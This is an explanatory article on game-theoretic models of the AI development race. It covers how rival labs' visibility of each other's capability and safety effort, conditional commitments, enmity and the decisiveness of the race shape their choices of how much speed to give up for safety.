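# Observable safety effort and conditional commitments in models of the AI race

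## What is an AI race model, and what might rivals see?

An AI race model is a simplified mathematical description of developers (companies or states) that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and must each decide how much speed to give up for safety. These models grew out of economists' work from around 1980 on patent races, in which firms rush their research because the first to invent takes most of the reward. AI race models add a possible disaster that becomes more likely when developers rush and may ruin the losers as well as the winner.

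At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why coordination is so difficult. Much of the answer depends on what each developer can see of the others, and on whether it can commit to responding to what it sees.

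### The parts of the model

Each developer has a capability, a number that moves it towards winning, and chooses a level of safety effort. Safety effort is whatever a developer gives up to lower the chance of disaster: money, staff and compute (chips and the data centres that run them) for safety work, or speed. In the basic version, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the developer with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. Suppose one developer has capability 1.4 and safety 0.8, and another has capability 1.2 and safety 0.5. Their scores are 0.6 and 0.7, so the less capable developer wins and the chance of disaster is 50%. It would have been 20% if the more careful developer had won.

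Later models change the rule for winning. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, set a fixed number of development steps, which developers can take faster by skipping safety procedures. At 1.5 times the normal speed, a race of 90 steps lasts 60 rounds. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, arriving early improves the odds of winning a commercial prize but does not guarantee it. *Racing to Ruin* has no finishing line. A firm earns profits continuously, and they rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. All of these rules reward being ahead, an assumption that may be wrong. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers, because they can borrow the pioneer's research and learn from its customers. If that holds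 in AI, the pressure to cut safety is weaker than race models imply.

Models also express the chance of disaster in several ways. Those that run over time usually use a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a probability of disaster of about 11%.

Models also differ in whom a disaster harms. In the main version of the model by Han and colleagues, a setback harms only the developer that took the risk, although they also analyse shared harm. In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, one disaster wipes out every developer's future profits. When harm is shared, a developer that speeds up bears only part of the danger it creates. Askell and colleagues stress that AI failures can also hurt people who are neither makers nor customers, but Gan's measure of what the labs would choose jointly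 counts only the labs' own stakes. When a race model shows "too little" safety, it is therefore often too little for the developers themselves, and the shortfall for everyone else may be larger.

### Why developers may choose less safety than they want

In a simple example, two equally capable developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or hasty. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 40, because the loser still benefits somewhat from a technology that works. A disaster leaves both with nothing. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. Otherwise, the hasty one always wins. A hasty winner causes a disaster 20% of the time, and a careful winner never does.

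Two careful developers each expect the average of 100 and 40, which is 70. Two hasty developers each expect 80% of that, or 56. When a hasty developer faces a careful one, the hasty developer expects 80% of 100, or 80, and the careful one expects 80% of 40, or 32. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 70, 70 | 32, 80 |
| **A is hasty** | 80, 32 | 56, 56 |

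If B is careful, A gets 80 by hurrying and 70 by taking care. If B is hasty, A gets 56 by hurrying and 32 by taking care. A does better by hurrying in both cases, and so does B by the same reasoning. They therefore both hurry and get 56 each, although both would prefer the 70 each they would get if both took care. Both hurrying is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Both taking care is not an equilibrium, because either developer could gain 10 by hurrying instead. Game theorists call this pattern of payoffs a Prisoner's Dilemma.

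A higher risk of disaster can improve the outcome. Suppose a hasty winner causes disaster 40% of the time and nothing else changes. Hurrying against a careful rival now yields 60, less than the 70 from taking care. Against a hasty rival, hurrying is still better, at 42 against 24. There are now two equilibria, one with both developers careful and one with both hasty, and the developers' problem is to reach the careful one. This is a Stag Hunt, and with these payoffs the game becomes one once the risk exceeds 30%. Which game the real race resembles is an open question. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a dataset of strategic scenarios, classifies capability races as Prisoner's Dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar division within a single model. When risk is low relative to profits, a firm wants to keep developing whatever its rival does, and when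 risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

In the riskier game, A's best choice depends on how much it trusts B. Askell and colleagues' general rule is to weight each payoff by the probability that the other side cooperates. If A puts the probability that B is careful at *p*, A's expected payoff is 70*p* + 24(1 − *p*) from care and 60*p* + 42(1 − *p*) from haste. Care is the better choice once *p* exceeds about 64%. In the first game, A does better by hurrying at any value of *p*, even if it is certain that B will be careful.

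### What a rival might see, and when

Knowing a rival's capability, safety spending or speed rarely reveals the other two. Capability is how advanced its systems are, which released models partly reveal. Safety spending is the money, compute and staff time it puts into safety work. Speed is how fast its capability is growing, including whether it has stopped. In the basic model, a rival that knew a developer's capability and final score could work out its safety level by subtraction. This is harder with real budgets. Gan divides a lab's compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, and compute that moves into capability research may come from either of the other two. A rival could therefore know the exact share going to capability research and still not know the safety share. Likewise, a lab that slows down may be holding back deliberately or may just be short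 of chips.

When a developer learns something about its rivals matters as much as what it learns. It may know how capable they are before it chooses its own safety level, or it may learn a rival's choice only after making its own. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose between safe and unsafe development over repeated rounds and could react to what the other had done in the previous round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduces this game, specifies that both companies must fix their choice for the round before either learns the other's.

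Rivals may also learn of an action only after a delay, called a monitoring lag. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms whose internal models stay hidden for a fixed period until deployment. Observation may also be faulty. Han and colleagues include a probability that unsafe conduct is detected in a given round, so some of it goes unnoticed. Ambiguity can be as damaging as concealment. Askell and colleagues caution that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement on responsible development, which leaves its rivals no clear threshold for responding.

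| Model or experiment | What a rival can see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capability, in one of three cases | Before choosing safety |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Whether a firm has stopped | At once, or after a random lag |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Capability, and so speed | At once, or after a fixed lag |
| Han and colleagues | Whether the last move was safe | After each round |
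| Fernández Domingos and Han | Whether the last move was safe | After each round |

Formal work has concentrated on observed capability and speed. Besides the models in the table, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares unknown, private and public information about capabilities. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states deploy a technology before they have learned to reduce its risks, and in its model the laggard's decision can depend on whether it has caught up with the leader. Fewer models let one developer see another's safety budget and adjust its own. The models by Han and his co-authors come closest, but their developers choose between a safe and an unsafe move rather than setting an amount. Gan's model includes a safety budget but holds it fixed while the labs choose their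 speed. A finding about visible capability therefore cannot be assumed to hold for visible safety spending.

### When seeing makes a difference

If both developers choose once and at the same time, neither can respond to what it later learns about the other's choice. Disclosing the choices afterwards would leave the payoffs, and therefore the equilibrium, unchanged. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh say that questions of observability do not arise in the original Armstrong model because developers make a single decision about safety. Their point is about observing a rival's actions, and knowing a rival's capability beforehand can still affect a developer's choice.

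If A chooses first and B sees the choice, both take care in the riskier game. B will match whatever A does, since 70 beats 60 if A takes care and 42 beats 24 if A hurries. A can foresee this, so it takes care to get 70 rather than 42. *Racing to Ruin* applies similar reasoning to firms that can stop at any time. Neither firm can react to what the other does at that same instant, but past a certain level of risk, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and then want to stop too. In the first game, with its 20% risk, letting B see A's choice doesn't help. B would still hurry after seeing A take care, since 80 beats 70. A foresees this, so both hurry.

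Even in that game, repeated play can make it worthwhile for both developers to be careful. Suppose a disaster costs A and B only the current round's payoff, and after each round there is a fixed chance of another. Each adopts a trigger strategy, a plan to be careful until it sees the other being hasty, and to be hasty from then on. A developer that breaks this pattern gets 80 instead of 70 once, a gain of 10, and then 56 instead of 70 in every later round, a loss of 14 each time. The expected losses outweigh the gain if the chance of another round is at least about 42%. The threat works only if the other side sees the breach. Observation makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual haste is still an equilibrium in which neither developer gains by being careful alone.

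### Observing, verifying and committing

Discussions of AI agreements often fail to distinguish observation, verification and commitment. Observation means that a developer learns what a rival has done. Verification is observation backed by evidence that the rival cannot easily fake. A commitment is a binding promise about future conduct, and it is conditional if what is promised depends on what others do.

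If a company releases no new models for six months, its rivals can see the gap but can't tell whether it has slowed development or is racing ahead in private. Even if it has slowed down, it could speed up again at any time.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to Gan, it provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and does not address how fast the labs develop AI. Even if an auditor confirmed that a lab's controls work as described, the lab would remain free to speed up development. The lab's competitors also might not learn what the auditor found.

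A developer can make a promise that others have no way to check. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 statement that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The statement has the form of a conditional commitment, but it names nobody to judge whether a project is close enough or safe enough, and its form does not establish how firmly it binds the company.

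The first payoff table shows why a developer might want all three. If B could commit in advance to matching A's choice, A would get 70 by being careful and 56 by being hasty, so it would be careful. B can keep that commitment only if it sees what A did, and A has reason to rely on it only if something prevents B from being hasty when A is careful, which would give B 80.

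## What happens when rivals see only each other's capability?

Armstrong and colleagues released their model as a technical report in 2013 and published it in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Developers in the model may see each other's capability, but never each other's safety level. Armstrong and colleagues conclude in the abstract that the danger increases as developers know more about each other's capabilities and their own. This holds only under certain conditions. Some of these are in the original paper, and Emery-Xu and colleagues later identified the most important one.

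### How a lead becomes safety

Safety levels run from 0 to 1, and the winner's level is the chance of avoiding disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a developer gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it dislikes a rival's success. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. In between, the harm is proportional to *e*, so at *e* = 0.4 a rival's success is 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

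Suppose two developers know that their capabilities are 1.4 and 1.2, so the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can win only by setting its own level slightly below *s* − 0.2. Winning that way is worth about *s* − 0.2 to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI works. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up is indifferent between the two when

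*s* − 0.2 = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = 0.2/*e*.

The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it loses or cuts its safety to just under 0.2 and wins.

The leader would lose if it were more careful than this. If it chose a safety level of 0.6, for example, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get from losing. The leader also has no reason to be less careful, since it already wins at 0.4. In equilibrium the runner-up's safety is 0.2, the scores tie at 1.0, and the leader wins the tie. Each developer works out the other's choice from the two capabilities, without seeing it. Emery-Xu and colleagues derive the same two safety levels as a limiting case of their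 own model.

When two developers are equally capable, neither has a lead it could give up for safety, so both choose zero safety and disaster is certain. A wider capability gap is always safer in this model, but that may not hold in a race that unfolds over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 dynamic model by Eoghan Stafford and co-authors in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

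Safety depends on enmity as much as on the lead. With a lead of 0.2, the safety level is 0.8 when enmity is 0.25 but only 0.2 when enmity is 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues name two sources of enmity. The first is an existing rivalry between the competitors. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if it had been racing Britain instead of Germany. The second is a technology that gives its owner a large advantage, which a slightly better fighter jet does not.

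Developers could reduce enmity by changing what the loser gets. Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the model, under which the winner gives part of any enormous profits to good causes. If it gives away half, and its rivals regard those donations as only 20% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.5 effectively falls to about 0.28. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster then drops from 60% to 28%. This works only if rivals believe the winner will pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

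### Why more information raised the risk

Armstrong and colleagues draw each developer's capability at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, µ, equally likely. When µ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a developer gains little by cutting safety. They compare three levels of information: developers know nobody's capability, not even their own; only their own; or everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two developers.

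| µ | Enmity | Disaster risk: no information | Disaster risk: own capability only | Disaster risk: all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |

With no information, both developers choose the same safety level and each expects to win half the time. A small cut in safety makes a developer slightly more likely to win, but it also makes disaster more likely in the half of cases it would have won anyway. In the first row of the table, the added risk of disaster outweighs the better chance of winning, so both choose full safety.

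A developer that knows it is weak has less to lose from cutting safety, because it would rarely have won otherwise. When two developers each know only their own capability, *x*, each chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to 1. In the first row, the weakest possible developer chooses 0 and the strongest chooses 0.67. Even the strongest chooses less than full safety because the scores are close together. Stronger developers give up more of their capability to safety, so all the scores fall within a range of 0.33, compared with 1 when nobody knows anyone's capability. The same small cut in safety therefore raises the chance of winning by three times as much.

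When developers know all the capabilities, the risk depends on the gap between them and comes from close races. A lead of 0.5 is enough for full safety, and in the first row the leader is at least that far ahead a quarter of the time.

Learning one's own capability raises the risk in every row, but learning the rival's as well lowers it in the first row and raises it in the last two. When developers know only their own capability, the winner is dangerous only if both developers are weak, and the probability of that falls with the square of µ. When they know both capabilities, the winner is dangerous if the two are close, and the probability of that falls only in proportion to µ. Public knowledge therefore becomes riskier than private knowledge as µ grows. By the formulas, the two are equally risky at a µ of about 1.67 when enmity is 0.5, and about 2.5 when enmity is 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues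 acknowledge in the body of the paper that public information can be safer when µ and enmity are low, so their abstract overstates the result.

The case with no information is the safest but also the least realistic. Armstrong and colleagues defended it in 2013 by arguing that organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers that routinely test their models against their competitors' now know much more. For a decision about disclosure, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns.

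Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to share what they know when µ and enmity are low, and to keep it private when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Secrecy that lowers the risk of a single, unregulated race could therefore also prevent the developers from agreeing to stop racing.

### When the better score does not always win

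In the Armstrong model, the smallest advantage in score wins the race for certain. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary version of the later journal article, call this assumption extreme. Real development involves luck, and a developer can't be sure what a bit more speed will achieve. They therefore make the chance of winning rise gradually with the advantage. If one developer's score exceeds the other's by *g*, it wins with probability

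1/(1 + exp(−*mg*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A score advantage of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at *m* = 5 and a 99% chance at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same kind of rule for a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose between racing and a moratorium, and there too, the speed gained by racing is worth more when the outcome is less uncertain.

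A little luck makes close rivals choose much more safety. If two developers are equally capable and know it, the equations give each a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1, whereas the Armstrong model gives zero. At an enmity of 0.5, they choose full safety if *m* is 4 or less, and 0.4 if *m* is 10. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and the same enmity, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 51% at *m* = 10 and about 15% at *m* = 5. With luck involved, cutting safety raises a developer's chance of winning only slightly but adds as much risk of disaster as before.

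Decisiveness also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues give, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, private knowledge is riskier when *m* is below about 6 and public knowledge is riskier above that. The differences are modest. The 2022 draft gives a disaster risk of 36% with private knowledge and 31% with public knowledge at *m* = 4, and of 45% and 47% at *m* = 7. (It prints an enmity of 0.2 for these figures, but they fit 0.9.)

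The ranking changes because developers that know each other's capability respond more strongly to a fall in decisiveness. Close rivals see that cutting corners no longer gains them much, so they quickly raise their safety. Developers that know they are far apart in capability have little reason to compete. A developer that knows only its own capability can't tell whether its rivals are close, so it raises its safety more slowly.

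High decisiveness does not always make openness harmful, however. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas describe a perfectly decisive race. With the same µ and enmity, they put the risk at about 49.5% whether or not rivals' capabilities are public. In the first row of the table, also for a perfectly decisive race, public knowledge is clearly safer. The effect of disclosure therefore depends on µ and enmity as well as decisiveness, and nobody has measured any of the three for AI.

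Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which either developer can cause a disaster, not just the winner. Overall safety is then a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels. The more weight the loser has, the less each developer benefits from its own care, and the less careful it is. With an enmity of 0.9 and no information about capabilities, equal weights cut each developer's safety to 55% of what it would be if only the winner's counted, as long as neither safety level reaches the maximum of 1. This change makes the race more dangerous in all three information cases, but the earlier result is reversed by decisiveness.

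### How decisive is the real race?

The 2022 draft links decisiveness to how well developers understand the path to advanced AI. A lead is likely to be decisive if they can get there by running known methods on more computing power, but luck plays a larger part if they still need new ideas. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading AI labs regularly published their capability results and still invested substantially in safety, which the Armstrong model would not predict for close rivals. They attribute this to uncertainty about the path of development. That is plausible, but low enmity would have the same effect in their model.

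Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending rose to 0.4% of American GDP by 1944, and the Trinity test went ahead although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same course, disclosing capabilities could help early in the race and do harm near the end.

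Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four more historical cases, one for each combination of public or private capability and a large or small gap. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the United States, believing itself far behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it started a space race. The example of large, publicly known gaps is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states don't try to catch up with the nuclear powers. The fourth case, South Africa's secret nuclear programme, is meant to show a small gap but fits less well, because South Africa had built only six weapons by 1990 and was still far behind the superpowers. With one case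 for each combination, the examples illustrate the model but do not test it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

### Choosing safety without seeing the rival's

In the earlier example, the developers have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.2 and an enmity of 0.5, and their expected payoffs in the Armstrong equilibrium are 0.4 and 0.2. If both chose full safety, the leader would still win and they would get 1 and 0.5, two and a half times their equilibrium payoffs. But the runner-up could then cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and expect almost 0.8 instead of 0.5.

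In either model, the leader could do nothing about this, because each developer chooses only once. A developer can adjust its safety to its rival's capability, but not to how careful that rival has been. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that in practice developers might lower their safety little by little, each reacting to the others, but their model represents only the end of that process. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave for future research a race in which states can reach agreements and make their conduct depend on each other's.

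## Does seeing a rival's safety effort raise or lower one's own?

When a developer can see its rival's safety effort before choosing its own, its response depends on whether the rival's effort makes its own more worthwhile or less. Safety efforts are strategic complements if more safety by one developer makes the other want more, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want less. The economists Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced these terms in a 1985 article on firms that compete in several markets.

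Writers on AI competition usually describe safety efforts as complements, meaning that a developer does more when its rivals do more and less when they do less. According to Askell and colleagues, a company that cuts its safety investment to go faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs too. This could continue until winning is barely worthwhile even for the winner. Bova and colleagues see the same chain of cuts in the Armstrong model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries, which may find it harder to accept safety measures that slow development if others don't seem to be taking comparable ones. By the same logic, visible care by one developer should make it easier for others to be careful.

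Economists who study public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have contributed, often predict instead that people contribute less when others already do, because a further contribution adds less. Two examples, invented for illustration, isolate these effects.

### When only the winner's safety counts

Two labs, A and B, are racing. A lab earns 1 if it wins and its system is safe, and nothing otherwise. A lab with safety level *s*ᵢ has a safe system with probability *s*ᵢ. If its rival's level is *s*ⱼ, it wins with probability 1/2 + *s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ, but never less than 0 or more than 1. Its expected payoff is therefore

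*s*ᵢ(1/2 + *s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ).

Extra safety makes a win more valuable but less likely. The lab's best reply to a rival with safety level *s*ⱼ is *s*ᵢ = 0.25 + *s*ⱼ/2, where these two effects balance. If the rival raises its safety by 0.1, the lab raises its own by 0.05. A more careful rival is slower, so the lab is more likely to win and therefore gains more from making its system safer.

If the labs choose at the same time, both choose 0.5, the only level that is a best reply to itself. Each expects a payoff of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The rule for winning is a linear version of the gradual rule used by Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose formula for equally capable developers also gives 0.5 when decisiveness is 4 and enmity is 1.

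Suppose instead that A chooses first and B sees its choice. A knows that B will raise its own safety by half as much as A does, so an extra 0.1 of safety lowers A's chance of winning by only 5 percentage points instead of 10. A's payoff becomes *s*(0.75 − *s*/2), where *s* is its own safety, which is highest at *s* = 0.75. B then chooses 0.625. A's expected payoff rises to 0.28 and B's to 0.39, while the chance of disaster falls to about 33%.

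B gains more than A because B is less careful and wins more often. Each lab would therefore rather go second, and both might wait for the other to make the first visible move. They would do better still if both chose full safety, for a payoff of 0.5 each. But a lab facing a fully safe rival could get 0.56 by lowering its own safety to 0.75, so visibility alone doesn't lead both to choose full safety.

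Lower enmity makes each lab respond more strongly to its rival's safety effort. If each lab valued a rival's safe success half as much as its own, its best reply would be 0.25 + 0.75*s*ⱼ. Both labs would then choose full safety even without seeing each other's choice.

### When safety is shared

In the second example, each lab's safety work protects both labs equally. If *S* is the total, each lab's payoff is

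*S* − *S*²/4 − *s*ᵢ²/2.

The first two terms are the benefit, which grows more slowly as total effort approaches 2. The last term is the lab's own cost. The best reply is now *s*ᵢ = (2 − *s*ⱼ)/3, so a lab cuts its effort by 0.1 when its rival adds 0.3, because the rival has already produced some of the benefit and further effort adds less.

When the labs choose at the same time, they again pick 0.5 each, for a total of 1. If A goes first and B sees its choice, A can cut its effort knowing that B will make up a third of the reduction. A chooses 4/11 (about 0.36) and B responds with 6/11 (about 0.55), so the total falls to 10/11. A gains slightly, but B loses more than that. The best total for the two labs together is 4/3, so letting B see A's choice moves them further from it.

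| | Only the winner's safety counts | Safety is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to a rival's *s*ⱼ | 0.25 + *s*ⱼ/2 | (2 − *s*ⱼ)/3 |
| Safety of A and B, choosing together | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Payoffs | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.625, 0.625 |
| Safety of A and B, A first and seen | 0.75, 0.625 | 0.36, 0.55 |
| Payoffs | 0.28, 0.39 | 0.64, 0.55 |
| Best for both labs together | 1, 1 | 0.67, 0.67 |

In both examples, A benefits when B does more for safety. A therefore does more if B will follow its lead, and less if B will compensate for what A leaves undone.

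The economist Hal Varian proved a general version of the second result in the 1990s. In his model, people contribute to a public good either simultaneously or in turn, and the total is never higher when they contribute in turn. In the simplest case, each unit that one person supplies replaces a unit from the other. Suppose A would buy 10 units alone and B would buy 8. If they choose simultaneously, A buys all 10 and B buys none. If A can visibly commit to buying nothing, B buys 8. A prefers this unless the last two units are worth more to A than the price of all ten.

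Gächter and colleagues tested Varian's model with pairs of players in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*. As Varian predicted, total contributions were lower when players moved in turn than when they moved at the same time. However, some second movers punished a low first contribution by giving less than the amount that would have earned them the most. First movers therefore gave more than the theory implies, and going first brought no advantage. In a follow-up, *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010), players could choose when to contribute. They avoided the harmful order, in which the person who values the good most commits early to giving little. Developers that refuse to let a rival exploit them might also limit free-riding, although a company has more at stake than a player in a laboratory and may care less about fairness.

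Free-riding can get worse when contributions build up over time, as safety research does. In Fershtman and Nitzan's *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods* (1991), someone who gives more today raises the total that others see tomorrow, and they then give less. Everyone anticipates this, so they all contribute less than they would if they had committed to a schedule at the start. Marx and Matthews's *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* is more hopeful. Its contributors also see only the running total, but if they are patient, have similar preferences and have a long time to contribute, there are equilibria in which they essentially complete the project. The results differ because Fershtman and Nitzan's contributors respond only to the size of the current total, whereas repeated play lets Marx and Matthews's contributors stop giving after a shortfall.

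Others may also learn something from a visible contribution. In Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2005), only one donor knows how good a charity is. The others copy that donor's decision, and because the informed donor expects this, it gives whenever giving is efficient. A leading lab that has seen dangerous behaviour in its own unreleased models would be in a similar position to the informed donor. A sudden, visible rise in its safety spending might convince its rivals that the danger is real and lead them to do more safety work, even if they would otherwise have left that work to the leader. They might also suspect the lab of trying to slow them down.

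### How accurately must the second developer see?

So far, B has seen A's choice perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even a slight error in observing the first move eliminates the advantage of moving first.

His reasoning is easiest to follow in the winner-only example. Suppose B reads A's safety level with a small error, and any reading is possible whatever A has done. B expects A to choose 0.75. If B reads 0.70, it attributes the difference to error and still chooses 0.625. But if B ignores its readings, A's choice can't influence B, and A does better by dropping to about 0.56. B can work this out, so it won't expect 0.75. The only pair of definite choices consistent with this reasoning is 0.5 and 0.5, the same as if B had seen nothing.

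When safety is shared, the same error helps. A can no longer shift work to B by visibly doing less, so the total rises from 10/11 back to 1. Imperfect observation therefore removes the benefit of a visible first move when efforts are complements and the harm when they are substitutes.

Bagwell's argument has less force if both sides would be content to stay careful anyway. In the Stag Hunt from the opening section, mutual care is therefore still possible when there are errors in observing the first move. But mutual haste, which perfect observation had ruled out, becomes possible again.

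van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on each player making one definite choice. If A sometimes varies its choice at random, B's readings become informative and B has a reason to act on them. They showed that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium of this kind, and that when the error is small, its outcome is close to the one under perfect observation.

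The winner-only example illustrates this when A can choose only 0.75 or 0.5, B can choose only 0.625 or 0.5, and 1% of B's readings of A's choice are wrong. In one equilibrium, A chooses 0.75 in 99% of cases, and B answers a high reading with 0.625. A low reading is equally likely to be a real cut or a false alarm. B responds to it by dropping to 0.5 about half the time, which is just enough to deter A from cutting its safety more often.

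*Perfect versus imperfect observability* also reports experimental evidence against Bagwell's prediction. Huck and Müller ran four versions of a game like his, each with a different signal quality, and the behaviour of experienced players did not support his result.

A similar difficulty arises when B must pay to observe A. If B is certain what A will do, it has no reason to pay for an inspection, and A then has no reason to behave as B expects. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), the second mover can buy a more or less precise signal. In this model too, an equilibrium with some randomness preserves the full value of moving first.

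A visible first move can therefore still be useful when rivals observe it with slight error, but the benefit then depends on which equilibrium the developers reach. A lab that exaggerates its safety budget creates a different problem, because the errors then all overstate its safety effort.

### Published findings, private safeguards and lost speed

Published safety research comes closest to the shared example. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes AI safety research as mostly intangible, with high initial costs and benefits that spill over to others, and concludes that developers probably undersupply exploratory research. If one lab publishes a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems, its rivals can use it and spend less on finding their own. They may cut back less than in the example, or even do more, if the published method makes their safety work more productive.

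A rival could also use a published finding to go faster. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces a model of the trade-off between safety and performance by Robert Trager and co-authors. The announcement describes a breakthrough, known to every company, that makes many AI systems safer with little loss of performance. Several years later, deployed systems may still be as risky as before, because companies can use the improvement to get more performance at the old level of risk. Sharing a finding therefore may not raise total safety by as much as the finding made possible.

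Private safeguards, such as testing a model before release or securing it against theft, protect only the lab that adopts them. They fit the winner-only case if they take up time, because a rival's safeguards then slow the rival down. Even without that delay, private safety work can be a strategic substitute. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that adapt the same language model and compete for customers. Each can spend money to reduce costly accidents with its own version. When one company does this, its costs fall and it takes sales from its competitors. With fewer sales, the competitors gain less from their own safety spending, so under Tsoy's profit formula they spend less. The model covers errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice, not catastrophes, but it shows that private safety spending does not by itself encourage rivals to match it.

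The complements argument best fits one kind of safety effort, slowing down, because a lab that slows down reduces the pressure on the others. How a rival responds may still depend on its position. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of visible capabilities, two firms race or pause while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the danger is moderate, there is one equilibrium in which both race and another in which both advance only as fast as safety knowledge. In the second, firms that are level hold back together, but if one is ahead, it may pause while the follower keeps racing until it catches up.

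Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster progress in safety makes the restrained equilibrium possible in more cases. Published safety research could therefore make a rival more willing to slow down, even while leading it to do less safety research of its own. But the racing equilibrium remains even when safety progress is very fast. Firms in the model cannot choose how much safety research to do, so the result does not establish whether they would do enough.

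A firm that delays its release can raise or lower its rival's safety effort. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. Both products may be unsafe, and they are more likely to share a flaw when their underlying technology is more similar. Releasing early wins a larger share of the later market.

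If private tests are reliable, a firm learns little by watching its rival's release. Releasing early may bring an expected loss at first, because a firm is liable for accidents, but two firms that release together split the market and therefore the loss. Each firm is then more willing to release early, or to wait, if the other does the same. Choi and colleagues call the resulting rush a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

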